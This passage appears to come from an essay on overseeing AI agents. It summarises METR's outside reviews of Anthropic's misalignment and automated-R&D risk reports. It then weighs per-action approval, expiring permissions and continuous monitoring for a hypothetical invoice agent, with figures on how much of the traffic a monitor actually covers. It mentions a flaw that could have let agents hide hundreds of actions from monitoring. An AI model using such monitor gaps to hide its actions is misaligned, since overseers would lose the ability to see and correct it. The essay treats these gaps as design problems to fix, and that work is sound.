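AI companies have begun to let outsiders review their judgments of risk. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), written for METR, examines Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of aims that people did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

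The reason they agree matters because it could stop being true when a more capable model arrives. An invoice agent might likewise have a clean record only because its payment limit is low. If the owner raises the limit because of that record, the company loses the protection that kept the record clean.

Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has since begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

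Deeper access led to a sharper disagreement on another subject, AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

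Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing such risks before researchers have a settled way to measure them. An invoice agent is much easier to audit, since a bank statement shows where the money went. Its auditor should still state, as METR did, which records were available and who could change the report before publication.

### Approve every action, let permissions expire, or monitor continuously

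The plan requires a person to approve only new bank accounts and the 60 large payments, which come to about three a day. Requiring approval for every action, as some people would, can stop a wrong payment before the money leaves, without relying on software to spot it. For the invoice agent, it would also mean about 190 approvals each working day, or 133 hours a month at two minutes each. The evidence on permission prompts suggests that clerks would soon stop reading the requests. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no real power to prevent, and a clerk with 190 approvals a day would be in that position. This objection is much weaker for the large payments because there are so few of them.

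Expiring permissions stop a forgotten agent from making payments indefinitely. If the owner leaves and nobody replaces them, the agent loses its power to pay on June 30. The best objection is that the owner will renew out of habit, or to avoid thousands of late payments. The plan reduces this pressure by letting the agent keep preparing payments after its approval expires, so a delay takes up some of the clerks' time but doesn't stop payments. Renewal also requires the auditor's signature. Neither measure helps if the supplier changes the model in February, because the expiry date is still months away.

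Continuous monitoring covers those months. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that such monitoring can detect mistakes and unauthorized actions, then trigger automatic safeguards or a human review. In one incident that Rein links to, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But OpenAI did not stop the run for another two and a half hours.

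A monitor can also miss part of what it is supposed to watch. METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal traffic from its stronger agents was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). METR also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of recent actions. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws that affected its safeguards in live use, but METR has not checked this.

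With the same coverage, the invoice agent's monitor would leave between 240 and 1,000 actions a month unread. The auditor should therefore draw the monthly sample from the bank's records and the invoice mailbox, because a sample from the monitor's log would miss those actions. The monitor should also be able to block payments by itself. At its usual pace the agent would take only about 14 actions in two and a half hours, but a faulty agent could act much faster, as Knight Capital's servers did. The daily limit in the banking software would then hold the loss to $300,000, even if the monitor missed the fault.
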